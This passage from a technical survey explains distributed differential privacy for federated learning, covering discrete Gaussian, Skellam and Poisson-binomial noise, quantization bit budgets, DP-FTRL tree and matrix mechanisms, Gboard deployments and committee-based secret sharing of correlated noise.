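where x runs over all whole numbers. The first factor is the desired bell curve. The second depends on whether z/2 falls on a whole number or halfway between two. For s = 0.5, it is 1.04 for even z and 0.74 for odd z, so odd totals are noticeably too rare. With wider noise, the position of z/2 hardly matters. At s² = 3, the log probabilities differ from those of a true discrete Gaussian by less than 10⁻¹².

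Some earlier designs overlooked this difference. Others had all clients generate one shared noise vector from a secret seed, which a single curious client could subtract from the sum.

### The privacy theorem

For n trustworthy clients, the mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP under zero-out adjacency with ρ equal to the smaller of

Δ²/(2nσ²) + τd and ½ · (Δ/(√n·σ) + τ√d)².

Without τ, both expressions reduce to the familiar (sensitivity)²/(2 · variance), since the clients' noise adds up to a variance of nσ². Here Δ is the sensitivity after rounding, and Δ² is the smaller of

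C² + γ²d/4 + √(2 ln(1/β)) · γ · (C + γ√d/2) and (C + γ√d)².

The term γ²d/4 is the most that rounding can add to the squared length on average, which happens when every coordinate lies halfway between two grid points. The term with β allows for random variation above that average. The last expression covers the worst case, in which rounding moves every coordinate by a full step.

The correction for the imperfect sum of discrete Gaussians is

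τ = 10 · Σₖ e^(−2π²(σ/γ)² · k/(k+1)),

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. Each term bounds the error from merging one more client's noise into the total. The proof replaces the actual noise with an ideal discrete Gaussian for each of the two neighbouring datasets. Each replacement contributes 5 to the factor of 10. The errors then accumulate over the d coordinates.

The correction shrinks very quickly as σ/γ grows. With 10,000 clients and a million parameters, noise of one grid step per client gives τ of about 0.0008, which is enough to push ρ above 0.3 on its own. With two grid steps, τd is less than 10⁻¹⁰. The modulus m doesn't appear in the theorem because reducing the noisy sum modulo m is post-processing.

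### How many bits a parameter needs

The modulus does affect accuracy. With B bits per parameter, m = 2^B and the totals can range from −γm/2 to γm/2. Kairouz and colleagues choose γ so that this range covers k standard deviations on either side of zero:

γ · 2^B = 2k · √(C²n²/d + (γ²/4 + σ²)n).

The terms under the root account for the sum of the updates, the rounding errors and the noise. A smaller k makes the grid finer but causes more totals to wrap around.

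Take the familiar example of 1,000 clients with C = 1 and ρ = 0.02 per round, now with 2²⁰ parameters. Without rounding, the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 5. With rounding it needs 5Δ. Solving the equation for γ, with β = e^(−1/2), gives the following results:

| Bits per parameter | k | Grid spacing γ | Extra noise due to rounding | Share of the update lost to wrap-around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
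| 14 | 2 | 0.0016 | 29% | about 40% |
| 14 | 3 | 0.0054 | 195% | about 5% |
| 14 | 4 | no solution | – | – |
| 16 | 2 | 0.0003 | 1.3% | about 40% |
| 16 | 3 | 0.0005 | 3% | about 5% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.0007 | 5.5% | about 0.2% |
| 18 | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.3% | about 0.2% |

The last column follows from the shape of the noise. A total just above the top of the range reappears at the bottom. If the true sum is positive, the noise pushes totals above the top more often than below the bottom, so wrapping pulls the average result towards zero. For a sum that is small compared with the noise, wrapping shrinks the average by a fraction of about 4kφ(k), where φ is the standard normal density.

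Rounding errors add little to the total error. With 16 bits and k = 4, they add an error of about 0.01 to each coordinate of the sum, while the noise has a standard deviation of 5.3. A coarse grid reduces accuracy mainly because rounding lengthens the vector, which then requires more noise. Repeated rounding limits the length to 1.06, compared with a worst case of 1.67.

This also explains why 14 bits aren't enough for k = 4. Even for an update close to zero, the theorem's bound on the length of the rounded vector is at least √d/2 = 512 grid steps. The noise therefore needs a standard deviation of at least 5 · 512 = 2,560 steps. Covering four standard deviations on each side takes 20,480 steps, but 14 bits provide only 16,384. A coarser grid doesn't help, because this minimum number of steps is the same for every γ.

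The minimum grows with √d, so doubling the number of parameters adds at most about half a bit per parameter. It also grows with the noise multiplier, so systems with less noise can use fewer bits. A later deployment on phones used 12 bits per parameter. In the example, using 16 bits per parameter makes the upload 2 MB, half of what it would be with the usual 32-bit numbers.

### Tests on handwriting and Stack Overflow

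Kairouz and colleagues compared their mechanism with Gaussian noise added by a trusted server. They used three tasks with user-level privacy:

| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Rounds | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated EMNIST: recognising handwritten characters | 3,400 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,018,174 |
| Stack Overflow: predicting a post's tags | 342,477 | 60 | 1,500 | 5,000,500 |
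| Stack Overflow: predicting the next word | 342,477 | 100 | 1,600 | 4,050,748 |

With enough bits, the discrete mechanism matched central Gaussian noise on all three, and 16 bits were essentially sufficient. A small gap remained on EMNIST at ε = 3 and k = 4. Kairouz and colleagues attribute it partly to the looser formula they used for amplification by sampling, which made them add slightly more noise than necessary.

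Twelve bits were too few for tag prediction, where training converged only at ε = 15, probably because of the minimum range. After padding, the model has 2²³ coordinates, so a rounded vector can be 1,448 steps long. Twelve bits provide 4,096 steps, which cover three standard deviations on each side only if the noise multiplier is below 0.47, and only a large ε permits such low noise.

A larger next-word test used 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits. Reaching a target accuracy of about 25.2% required a noise multiplier as low as 0.07. Kairouz and colleagues calculated an ε of about 10 for a multiplier of 0.5 and about 234 for 0.3. At 0.07, a single participation has ρ = 1/(2 · 0.07²), or about 102, which gives hardly any formal protection. The experiment shows that integer noise can replace Gaussian noise without loss, but it does not show that the model can reach this accuracy with meaningful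 privacy.

All the reported ε values also rely on amplification by sampling, so they don't apply to the server, as Kairouz and colleagues acknowledge. For the server, the privacy loss from each of the 44 rounds that the average EMNIST client joins counts in full. The calculations also use formulas for Poisson sampling, although the server drew a fixed number of clients in each round.

### Skellam noise

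Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, removed the need for τ by using noise that keeps the same type of distribution when summed. A Skellam variable is the difference between two independent Poisson variables. If each has mean μ/2, the difference has mean zero and variance μ. Sums of independent Poisson variables are also Poisson, so if n clients each add independent Skellam noise with variance μ/n, the total is exactly Skellam noise with variance μ.

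The privacy bound is slightly more complicated than for Gaussian noise. For every whole-number order α above 1,

D_α ≤ αΔ₂²/(2μ) + min{((2α − 1)Δ₂² + 6Δ₁)/(4μ²), 3Δ₁/(2μ)}.

All quantities are in grid steps. Δ₂ is the usual sensitivity, and Δ₁ is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The first term is the Gaussian bound, and the rest is the extra privacy loss from using Skellam noise. Because the bound isn't a simple multiple of α, accountants track it order by order with RDP.

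Δ₁ can be up to √d times as large as Δ₂, a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. The extra term is still small on a fine grid, because its denominator contains μ² and μ is very large there. In the 16-bit example with k = 4, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 8,000 steps. At order 2, the Gaussian term is 0.04 and the extra term is about 10⁻⁹.

The two mechanisms differ most when many clients each add very little noise. Agarwal and colleagues consider 10,000 clients answering a query with sensitivity 1. The total noise has a standard deviation of 50, and each client's share has a scale of 0.5. At order 2, the divergence is 0.0004 for Gaussian noise and at most 0.00040036 for Skellam noise, while the bound for summed discrete Gaussians exceeds 723.

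That enormous figure comes from the correction term and greatly exaggerates the privacy risk. The variance of each client's noise is only about 14% below its nominal value, and by the central limit theorem the sum of 10,000 shares is close to Gaussian except far out in the tails. Still, the privacy guarantee has to rest on a proven bound. A finer grid would shrink the correction but require more bits.

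For model training, where the quantization grid is finely spaced, the choice between Skellam and discrete Gaussian noise hardly affects accuracy. The two performed equally well on EMNIST, next-word prediction and a set of Shakespeare's plays. (The ε values for Shakespeare assume a million clients, although the data contain only 715 speaking roles.) The main advantage of Skellam noise is convenience, since standard packages such as NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch include Poisson samplers. Of the two discrete Gaussian samplers that Agarwal and colleagues tried, one could be 1,000 times slower than Skellam sampling and the other up to 40% slower. However, fast library samplers often use floating-point approximations, so a deployment that needs the exact guarantee would have to use a slower, exact sampler. Bao and colleagues used the fast samplers in their experiments.

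### Treating rounding as part of the noise

Both mechanisms first limit the length of the rounded vector and then calculate the noise for that length. Bao and colleagues instead analyse the randomness from rounding and noise together. In their Skellam mixture mechanism, a client with the value 2.3 sends 2 plus Skellam noise with probability 70% and 3 plus Skellam noise with probability 30%. This is the same as stochastic rounding followed by noise, but clients never have to repeat the rounding.

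The privacy guarantee depends on

Σⱼ (xⱼ² + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)),

where xⱼ is a coordinate in grid steps and pⱼ is the fractional part of its absolute value. This is the average squared length after rounding. Clients clip their updates so that it doesn't exceed a limit c, normally (C/γ)². If the total noise has variance v, the Rényi divergence is at most

D_α ≤ ((1.2α + 1)/2) · c/v.

The bound for Gaussian noise has α in place of 1.2α + 1, so the mixture bound is 1.3 to 1.7 times as high for orders between 2 and 10. The mixture bound holds only up to a maximum order, which depends on the noise and on a further limit on each coordinate, so it gives an RDP guarantee but no single ρ for all orders.

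As Bao and colleagues say, the mechanism avoids the increase in sensitivity from rounding, but its clipping rule can shrink updates considerably. For coordinates smaller than one grid step, xⱼ² + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) equals |xⱼ|, so the rule limits the sum of the absolute values. In one of their settings, an update has 65,536 coordinates after padding and a maximum length of 64 steps. After rotation, a typical coordinate of a full-length update is about 0.25 steps, and the absolute values add up to about 13,000. The limit is 64² = 4,096, so clipping shrinks the update to less than a third of its original length. The discrete Gaussian mechanism would leave the update intact here but need 2.25 times as much noise.

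By that comparison, the mixture mechanism reduces the signal more than the noise. Its advantage is that the totals fit into fewer bits. Shrinking the updates also does less harm than expected because the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which largely compensates for changes in gradient scale.

The tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, fit this explanation. Each client held a single image, and the network had 63,610 parameters. With 6 bits per parameter, only the mixture mechanism produced a useful model in every setting. With 8 bits, ε = 3 and 240 clients per round, it beat the discrete Gaussian and Skellam mechanisms by about 6% on MNIST and 10% on Fashion-MNIST. With 10 bits, those two almost matched central noise, and the mixture mechanism was 0.5% to 1% worse than central noise for ε of 2 or more.

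### Encoding an update in the bias of a coin

Another way to avoid a wide range is to stop adding noise altogether. In the Poisson-binomial mechanism, which Chen, Özgür and Kairouz proposed in 2022, each client flips a fixed number of coins for every parameter and sends the number of heads. The client's value only changes the bias of the coins. If x lies between −a and a, the probability of heads is

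½ + θx/a,

where θ is a small number that controls privacy. With b flips per client, the server subtracts nb/2 from the total number of heads and multiplies by a/(bθ). On average, the result equals the true sum.

The total always lies between 0 and nb, so a large enough modulus rules out wrap-around. In the running example, one flip per client and parameter gives totals between 0 and 1,000, which fit into 10 bits. If we treat these totals as approximately Gaussian, ρ = 0.02 requires θ of about 0.003, so the chance of heads ranges from 49.7% to 50.3%. The estimated sum has the same noise of 5 as in the central model.

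This calculation assumes all coordinates of an update have the same size. In practice they vary even after flattening, and *a* must be large enough for the largest coordinate, so the noise is somewhat higher. The comparison with the discrete Gaussian mechanism's 16 bits still shows the benefit of a bounded range. Additive noise needs a wider range as privacy gets stricter, whereas the Poisson-binomial mechanism only needs a smaller θ or fewer flips.

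The mechanism also uses coins, as cpSGD does, but avoids its infinite privacy loss. In cpSGD, a client's value shifts the total, which makes some outcomes impossible. Here the client's value only makes heads slightly more or less likely, so every total remains possible and the privacy loss is bounded. Like the Skellam mixture, the mechanism accepts real-valued inputs without repeated rounding, but Skellam noise is unbounded and can still make totals wrap around.

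### The fewest bits a client can send

All these mechanisms send at least one number for every parameter. Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022) that this is often unnecessary. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a client needs to send

min(n²ε², d)

bits in total to match the accuracy of the central model. They proved that this many bits are sufficient and that no scheme based on secure aggregation can manage with fewer.

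A rough calculation shows where n²ε² comes from. The privacy noise in the average update has a squared length of about C²d/(n²ε²). Before rounding, each client could compress its update to q numbers with a shared random linear projection. Because the projection is linear, the sum of the compressed updates equals the compressed sum, so secure aggregation still works. Reconstructing the average from q numbers introduces a squared error of about C²d/q. If q is n²ε², this error is about as large as the privacy noise, so sending more numbers would bring little benefit.

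With 100 clients and ε = 1, n²ε² is 10,000, or 1% of the parameter count of a million-parameter model. With 1,000 clients it equals the parameter count, so compression no longer helps. In experiments, Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reduced communication to less than 1.78 bits per parameter in realistic privacy settings without lowering test accuracy.

### Statistics without a trusted collector

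*Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) uses summed integer noise outside model training, to answer large sets of counting questions, such as how many people of each age and sex live in each area. The high-dimensional matrix mechanism (HDMM) is an existing method for a trusted data collector. It adds noise to a smaller set of well-chosen combinations of counts and reconstructs the answers from them, instead of adding noise to each answer separately.

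In the distributed version, the server publishes the matrix that defines these combinations. Each client applies it to its own records, multiplies the results by a scale factor, drops the decimals and adds discrete Gaussian noise before secure aggregation. The experiments used a scale factor of 1,000, so dropping the decimals changes a total over 1,000 clients by less than 1. As in *Secure Summation via Subset Sums*, the variance of each client's noise is the required variance divided by the number of honest clients.

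The guarantee is again a zCDP bound with a correction for the sum of discrete Gaussians. Sedimo and colleagues give a smaller correction than the 2021 theorem, with a more favourable exponent and no factor for the number of measurements. The difference has no practical effect at their scale factors. For ρ = 0.1, 5,000 clients and a scale factor of 100, their formula gives about 10⁻⁸⁵, while the 2021 formula gives about 10⁻⁴² per measurement.

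In simulations with questions based on US census tables, 3,000 clients completed the protocol in 8.3 seconds with an honest-but-curious server and 41.8 seconds with protection against participants who break the rules. Each client exchanged less than half a megabyte of data. The protocol was as accurate as the central method when no clients were corrupt, and nearly as accurate when 5% were. Local noise had roughly ten times the error, as did a scheme in which a trusted intermediary shuffles the clients' reports before the server sees them.

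## Noise correlated across rounds, 2021 to 2026

All the mechanisms so far draw independent noise in every round. If the server takes plain gradient steps, the model after t rounds is the starting model plus a multiple of the sum of all t updates, and the noise builds up in that sum. With a standard deviation of 5 per round, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 158 after 1,000 rounds.

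A server that records the noise it adds can subtract part of that noise in later rounds. This makes each update noisier but keeps the running total closer to its true value.

### Training without random sampling

Amplification by sampling would allow less noise per round, but the changing availability of phones makes random selection hard to guarantee. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server must either wait or take them all, in which case the selection isn't random. Having phones check in at random times also requires many available phones, and would have required complex changes to Google's system. Google began training models on phones with clipping and server-side noise in 2020, but without uniform sampling the training had no meaningful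 formal privacy guarantee.

In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) removed the need for sampling by using differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader (DP-FTRL). This is a private version of follow-the-regularized-leader, a learning method that computes each new model from the sum of all past gradients. If the parameters can take any value, DP-FTRL is equivalent to gradient descent with correlated noise.

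### A tree for eight rounds

DP-FTRL groups rounds into blocks and adds separate Gaussian noise to each block's total. Eight rounds give 15 blocks, which form a binary tree: eight blocks of one round, four of two (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), two of four, and one of eight. The server can then compute any running sum by adding a few of the noisy totals.

Suppose clients clip their updates to length 1 and each takes part once. A client in round 3 contributes to four blocks of rounds: 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. It can shift each block's total by up to 1, so the squared sensitivity is 4 and ρ = 4/(2σ²). For ρ = 0.02, each block needs noise with variance 100, whereas independent noise needs a variance of 25 per round.

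| Running sum up to round | Blocks to add | Noise variance with the tree | Noise variance with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 200 | 75 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 200 | 125 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 200 | 150 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 300 | 175 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 100 | 200 |

The cancellation is visible in round 4. That round's update is the running sum up to round 4 minus the running sum up to round 3, so its noise is the noise of block 1–4 minus the noise of blocks 1–2 and 3. The noise variance is 300 in the update but back down to 100 in the running sum.

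Over eight rounds, the tree is worse on average. It does better in longer runs because the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With 1,024 rounds, a client contributes to 11 blocks, so each block needs noise with a variance of 275. A running sum uses five blocks on average, giving a variance of about 1,375, compared with 12,800 for independent noise. After the last round, the variance is 275 for the tree and 25,600 for independent noise.

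The tree also contains redundant information, so the server can estimate the total for rounds 1 and 2 either from block 1–2 or by adding blocks 1 and 2. Averaging the two estimates, with a weight of two thirds on the direct one and one third on the sum, lowers the variance from 100 to 67. Repeating this at every level lowers the variance of the eight-round total to 53. Honaker described this refinement in 2015, and DP-FTRL uses an efficient version of it.

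### Clients that come back

A client that takes part twice can shift a block containing both rounds by 2, which adds 4 to the squared sensitivity. In the eight-round tree, rounds 1 and 2 have three blocks in common and one each of their own, so the squared sensitivity for a client in both is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14. Rounds 1 and 5 have only the block of eight in common and three each of their own, which gives 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. With independent noise, the squared sensitivity is 2 in both cases.

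The accounting therefore needs the maximum number of participations per client and the minimum separation between them in rounds. For trees that cover several passes over the data, the analysis in the conference version of the DP-FTRL paper did not account for the fact that one user can contribute to several single-round blocks and more than once to a larger block. Kairouz and colleagues later corrected this error.

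Even after the correction, DP-FTRL clearly beat independent noise without amplification at all privacy levels. It also beat independent noise with amplification when ε was large enough, though the correction raised that threshold for training with many passes over the data.

### One Gaussian release for the whole run

The tree is one case of a more general method, the matrix mechanism. Let row t of a matrix X be the sum of the clipped updates in round t. Multiplying X by A, a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gives all the running sums. Now write A as a product BH. (The literature usually calls the second matrix C, but here C is the clipping bound.) The server adds independent Gaussian noise Z to HX and multiplies by B:

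B(HX + Z) = AX + BZ.

For privacy purposes, the whole training run is a single Gaussian release, HX + Z. Multiplying by B is post-processing. If every entry of Z has standard deviation σ, then

ρ = s²C²/(2σ²),

where s is the largest distance by which one client with updates of length 1 can move HX under the permitted participation pattern. With the noise multiplier σ/C, this becomes s² divided by twice the squared noise multiplier. In the tree, each row of H represents a block and has ones for the rounds in that block. Independent noise corresponds to H being the identity matrix.

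The formula still holds when later updates depend on earlier noisy models, if each row of HX uses only the current and earlier rounds. Given all earlier outputs, the next row is an ordinary Gaussian release with a known maximum shift. The squared shifts sum to at most s²C², so the privacy filter argument applies.

In a two-round example, let H have rows (1, 0) and (½, 1). The noise is z₁ in round 1 and z₂ − ½z₁ in round 2, so the running sums have noise z₁ and ½z₁ + z₂. A client in round 1 also affects the second row of HX, which raises the squared sensitivity from 1 to 1.25. At equal ρ, the two running sums have noise variances of 1.25 and 1.56, for a total of 2.81, compared with 1 and 2, for a total of 3, with independent noise.

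An optimiser can search for the H that minimises the total squared noise in the running sums. For a fixed ρ, σ² must be proportional to s², so this total is proportional to s² times the sum of the squared entries of B. Less noise in the running sums doesn't necessarily mean a better model. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) analyses the learning error directly. For linear regression, it derives precise bounds showing how the improvement over independent noise depends on the condition number and effective dimension.

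### The Gboard language models

Google first used DP-FTRL in production to train a model that predicts the next word in Spanish for Gboard, its phone keyboard. The model had about 1.3 million parameters and trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. Each phone took part at most once every 24 hours. McMahan and Thakurta reported ρ = 0.81 in February 2022 and believed the model was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal privacy guarantee.

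By 2023 there were more than twenty such models, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, again used at least 6,500 clients per round and a noise multiplier of 7. A timer on each phone enforced the separation between participations. Some of the next-word models show how much ρ depends on participation:

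| Language | Rounds | Minimum separation | Maximum participations | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 622 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Spanish (Spain), with secure aggregation | 1,750 | 349 | 4 | 0.52 |
| US English | 2,800 | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |

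Counting blocks reproduces these values. For the Spanish model with ρ = 0.35, the 1,900 rounds split into complete trees of 1,024, 512, 256 and fewer rounds. In the worst case, a client takes part once in each half of the largest tree and once in the tree of 512. The first two participations each affect ten blocks of their own and together shift the block of 1,024 by 2. The third affects ten more blocks. The squared sensitivity is 10 + 10 + 2² + 10 = 34, so ρ = 34/(2 · 49) = 0.35. For the 2022 model, a client could take part up to six times, at least 313 rounds apart. With the same noise, its squared sensitivity of 79 gives the reported ρ = 0.81.

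With independent noise, a noise multiplier of only 2.1 would be enough for ρ = 0.35 over three participations. But after 1,900 rounds, the noise in the running sum would have a standard deviation of 91 clipping bounds. The tree combines seven blocks at that point, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most 19 clipping bounds, even without Honaker's refinement.

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ρ from 0.25 to 1.86 corresponds to ε from 4.49 to 13.69. The guarantee covers all the data on one device under zero-out adjacency. It doesn't include the privacy loss from tuning the training settings or choosing the final version of the model.

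The large number of clients made it possible to add so much noise. On more than three language tasks, Xu and colleagues compared 500 clients and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 clients and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average update is nearly the same, and so was the final accuracy, but for a given participation pattern, ρ is about 168 times lower in the larger setting. However, larger rounds use up the population faster, so phones have to participate again sooner. With an estimated 830,000 phones, the model for Portugal could have had a separation of at most 128 rounds, and its actual separation was 54. Pretraining on public web text also helped, saving about 1,000 rounds in one test.

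In five European languages, the new models predicted 7.7% to 12.5% more words correctly than the simpler word-sequence models they replaced. In US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the new models performed about as well as neural networks trained without differential privacy.

### Who added the noise

In all of these models the server added the noise, so the guarantee is central and depends on Google running the mechanism correctly. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation. In those two, phones clipped, rotated and rounded their updates, and the server received the exact sum before adding the tree noise. Secure aggregation hid individual updates from the server, but the ρ values don't limit what the server could learn from the sums. The US English model with secure aggregation has a lower ρ because it trained for fewer rounds and phones participated less often.

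*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, describes the US English model launched in June 2023 as combining DP-FTRL with secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy. However, Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude noise added on the clients, and their algorithm for the two models contains none, so the white paper's description does not establish that the phones' own noise gave a formal guarantee against the server.

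### Banded and buffered noise

Later production systems improved on the tree with the banded matrix mechanism. It allows non-zero entries of H only near the diagonal, so each round affects only b̂ consecutive rows of HX, starting with its own. If a client's participations are at least b̂ rounds apart, they affect separate rows and their squared sensitivities add up. An optimiser chooses the non-zero entries. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that this was the first matrix mechanism other than the tree to succeed in a production federated system. With all other settings fixed, it lowered the ρ of one language model from 0.52 to 0.24.

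But it is harder to use than the tree. Engineers must estimate the number of rounds and the minimum separation before training, and performance drops quickly if training runs longer or phones return sooner than expected. If a timer in hours sets the separation, its length in rounds is known only after training. The server must also store b̂ noise vectors, each as long as the model, and b̂ is typically in the hundreds or thousands. For these reasons, production systems still used the tree more often in 2024.

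Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) noise needs far less storage. A Toeplitz matrix has equal entries along each diagonal, so the effect of old noise depends only on its age. A BLT mechanism summarises the past in a few buffers s₁, s₂ and so on, which start at zero. In each round the server draws fresh noise z and adds

ẑ = z − Σⱼ ωⱼsⱼ

to the sum of the updates. It then replaces each buffer sⱼ with θⱼsⱼ + ẑ. The weights ωⱼ control how much old noise the server subtracts, and the decay factors θⱼ control how quickly each buffer forgets. With one buffer and ω = ½, the first two rounds match the two-round example.

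The storage figures below assume 6.4 million parameters, the size of the largest Gboard models in 2023, and four bytes per number.

| Mechanism | Noise | Vectors to store | Storage | Sensitivity to wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2,000 rounds | high | 11 | 0.28 GB | low |
| Banded, b̂ = 400 | lowest | 400 | 10 GB | medium |
| BLT | low | about 4 | 0.10 GB | low |

McMahan and colleagues tested BLT noise on four language models in the production system. It gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than the tree mechanism and came close to the banded mechanism. In 2025, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* described industrial use of correlated noise as global in scale. In Gboard, the server still generates the noise for these mechanisms.

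### Why phones can't easily supply correlated noise

Independent noise is easy to divide among phones, and Google has done so for Smart Text Selection, a feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. Correlated noise is harder to divide because each round's noise depends on noise added in earlier rounds. In the two-round example, round 2 must subtract half of z₁, but z₁ is a sum of small shares from phones that have since gone offline and may not return for days, if ever.

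The server can't keep z₁ for them, because it could subtract z₁ from the noisy sum of round 1 to get the exact sum. Holding the noise in masked form isn't enough either. Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2024) point out in a preprint of *DMM* that a dishonest server could leave out some of the masked noise or change its scale before unmasking the result. In their solution, the distributed matrix mechanism, each group of clients passes the noise to the next group in secret shares.

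### Passing shares from one committee to the next

The clients in one round form a committee. Besides computing its update, each client draws discrete Gaussian noise, and the committee then works as follows:

1. Each client clips, rotates and rounds its update as in the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism. It splits the update and its noise into secret shares, one of each for every committee member.
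2. The members add up the shares they receive, which gives them shares of the total update and the total noise.
3. They combine these with shares of the noise from earlier rounds, using the weights prescribed by the matrix mechanism. They send the results to the server, which can reconstruct only the noisy update.
4. They pass shares of all the noise still needed to the next committee.

Members can pass a shared secret to new members without anyone learning it. In the earlier example modulo 11, the secret 7 had shares 1 and 6. The secret is always twice the share at x = 1 minus the share at x = 2, and 2 · 1 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first member splits its share 1 with the line 1 + 2x and sends the values 3 and 5, one to each of two new members. The second splits its share 6 with the line 6 + 3x and sends them 9 and 1 in the same order. The new members apply the same weights to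 what they receive. The first new member gets 2 · 3 − 9 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11, and the second gets 2 · 5 − 1 = 9. These are shares of the secret 7 on a new line, 7 + x.

This way, every member sends every new member a share for each secret, so a committee of n sends n² messages per secret. Bienstock and colleagues avoid most of these messages by packing k secrets into one polynomial. A member holding shares of k such polynomials packs those k shares into a new polynomial, so the n² messages carry k² secrets. With k = n/3, passing on each secret takes nine messages, regardless of the committee's size.

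With this choice of k, the protocol works as long as fewer than a third of each committee's members are corrupt or drop out. Corrupt members can distort the server's result, but only by an amount that doesn't depend on the other clients' data, so they can't weaken the differential privacy guarantee by sending false shares. The proof also allows a corrupt server, but it assumes that every committee has few enough corrupt members, although in practice the server chooses the committees.

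### Accuracy and cost of the distributed matrix mechanism

Bienstock and colleagues compared their mechanism with the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, which uses independent noise, by training models with 40 clients per round. At the same ε, their mechanism was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate at predicting the next word on Stack Overflow and about 4 points more accurate at recognising handwritten characters. On Stack Overflow it was nearly as accurate as the central banded mechanism. Only the ε values for independent noise included amplification by sampling, which gave independent noise an advantage in the comparison.

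The cost depends on how much old noise the committee has to pass on. An optimised matrix requires the noise from every earlier round, whereas the tree requires only about log₂ T vectors for T rounds. The following costs are per client and round, for a committee of 64:

| Method | Next word: computation | Next word: data | Handwriting: computation | Handwriting: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | 0.06 s | 16.2 MB | 0.06 s | 4.07 MB |
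| Passing on noise, tree | 0.41 s | 25.1 MB | 0.09 s | 5.73 MB |
| Passing on noise, optimised matrix | 7.69 s | 4.68 GB | 3.34 s | 828 MB |
| Same as above, without packing | – | 2.13 TB | – | 379 GB |

In their preprint, Bienstock and colleagues estimated that, with 20,000 clients and the handwriting model, the tree would require 60 KB per client and an optimised matrix 4.3 MB. The matrix figure is for the round that requires the most data, near the end of training. Because the tree was only slightly less accurate, they consider it the better choice in practice. Larger committees reduce the data per client, but with 20,000 members, every client must prepare a separate encrypted share for each member of the next committee.

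### Fractional weights and integer noise

The privacy theorem for the distributed matrix mechanism has the same form as the one for the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, with the sensitivity multiplied by s. If each of n clients adds noise with standard deviation σ, then on a fine grid ρ is close to s²Δ²/(2nσ²), where Δ is the maximum length of an update after rounding. The proof uses a result about discrete Gaussian noise that holds only when a client's data shift the noisy values by whole numbers of grid steps. The tree meets this condition because its H contains only zeros and ones. An optimised H generally has fractional entries, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

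In the two-round example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers and the clients supply whole-number noise z₁ and z₂. The server receives x₁ + z₁ in round 1 and x₂ + z₂ − ½z₁ in round 2. The second value is a whole number only if z₁ is even, so the server can tell whether z₁ is even or odd and then use the first value to work out whether x₁ is even or odd. A client whose data change x₁ by 1 would be exposed with certainty, however large the noise. Multiplying everything by 2 avoids fractions but still reveals this, because the second value is then odd exactly when z₁ is odd.

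The theorem therefore establishes the guarantee for the tree but not for the optimised matrix used in the experiments. One remedy is to release HX + Z directly, rounding the entries of H to a fixed grid and drawing the noise on a grid fine enough to contain every possible value of HX. Committees would then have to pass on earlier sums of updates instead of earlier noise.

This difficulty also affects BLT noise, which would otherwise be attractive because it requires transferring only about four vectors. Repeated multiplication by a decay factor such as 0.9 produces ever more decimal places, which no fixed grid can represent exactly. Bienstock and colleagues write that their protocol can easily use BLT noise, but *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that BLT matrices don't work well with rounded values and restricts its protocol to banded matrices.

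### Keeping the noise on the server under encryption

Ball and colleagues keep the stored vectors encrypted on the server and have the clients pass on only the key. Each client holds a share of one long-lived key and uses it to encrypt its input. Adding the ciphertexts gives an encryption of the total under the full key, which nobody holds. The server can also form weighted sums of encrypted totals from different rounds. To decrypt such a sum, each current client contributes a partial decryption. Together, these reveal only that sum. The clients then split their key shares among the clients of the next round.

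Dropouts would break the chain, so clients also give shares of the key material to helpers in a later round. If a client drops out, the helpers let the server reconstruct that client's key share. A second mask, as in the 2017 secure aggregation protocol, protects any input the client had already sent.

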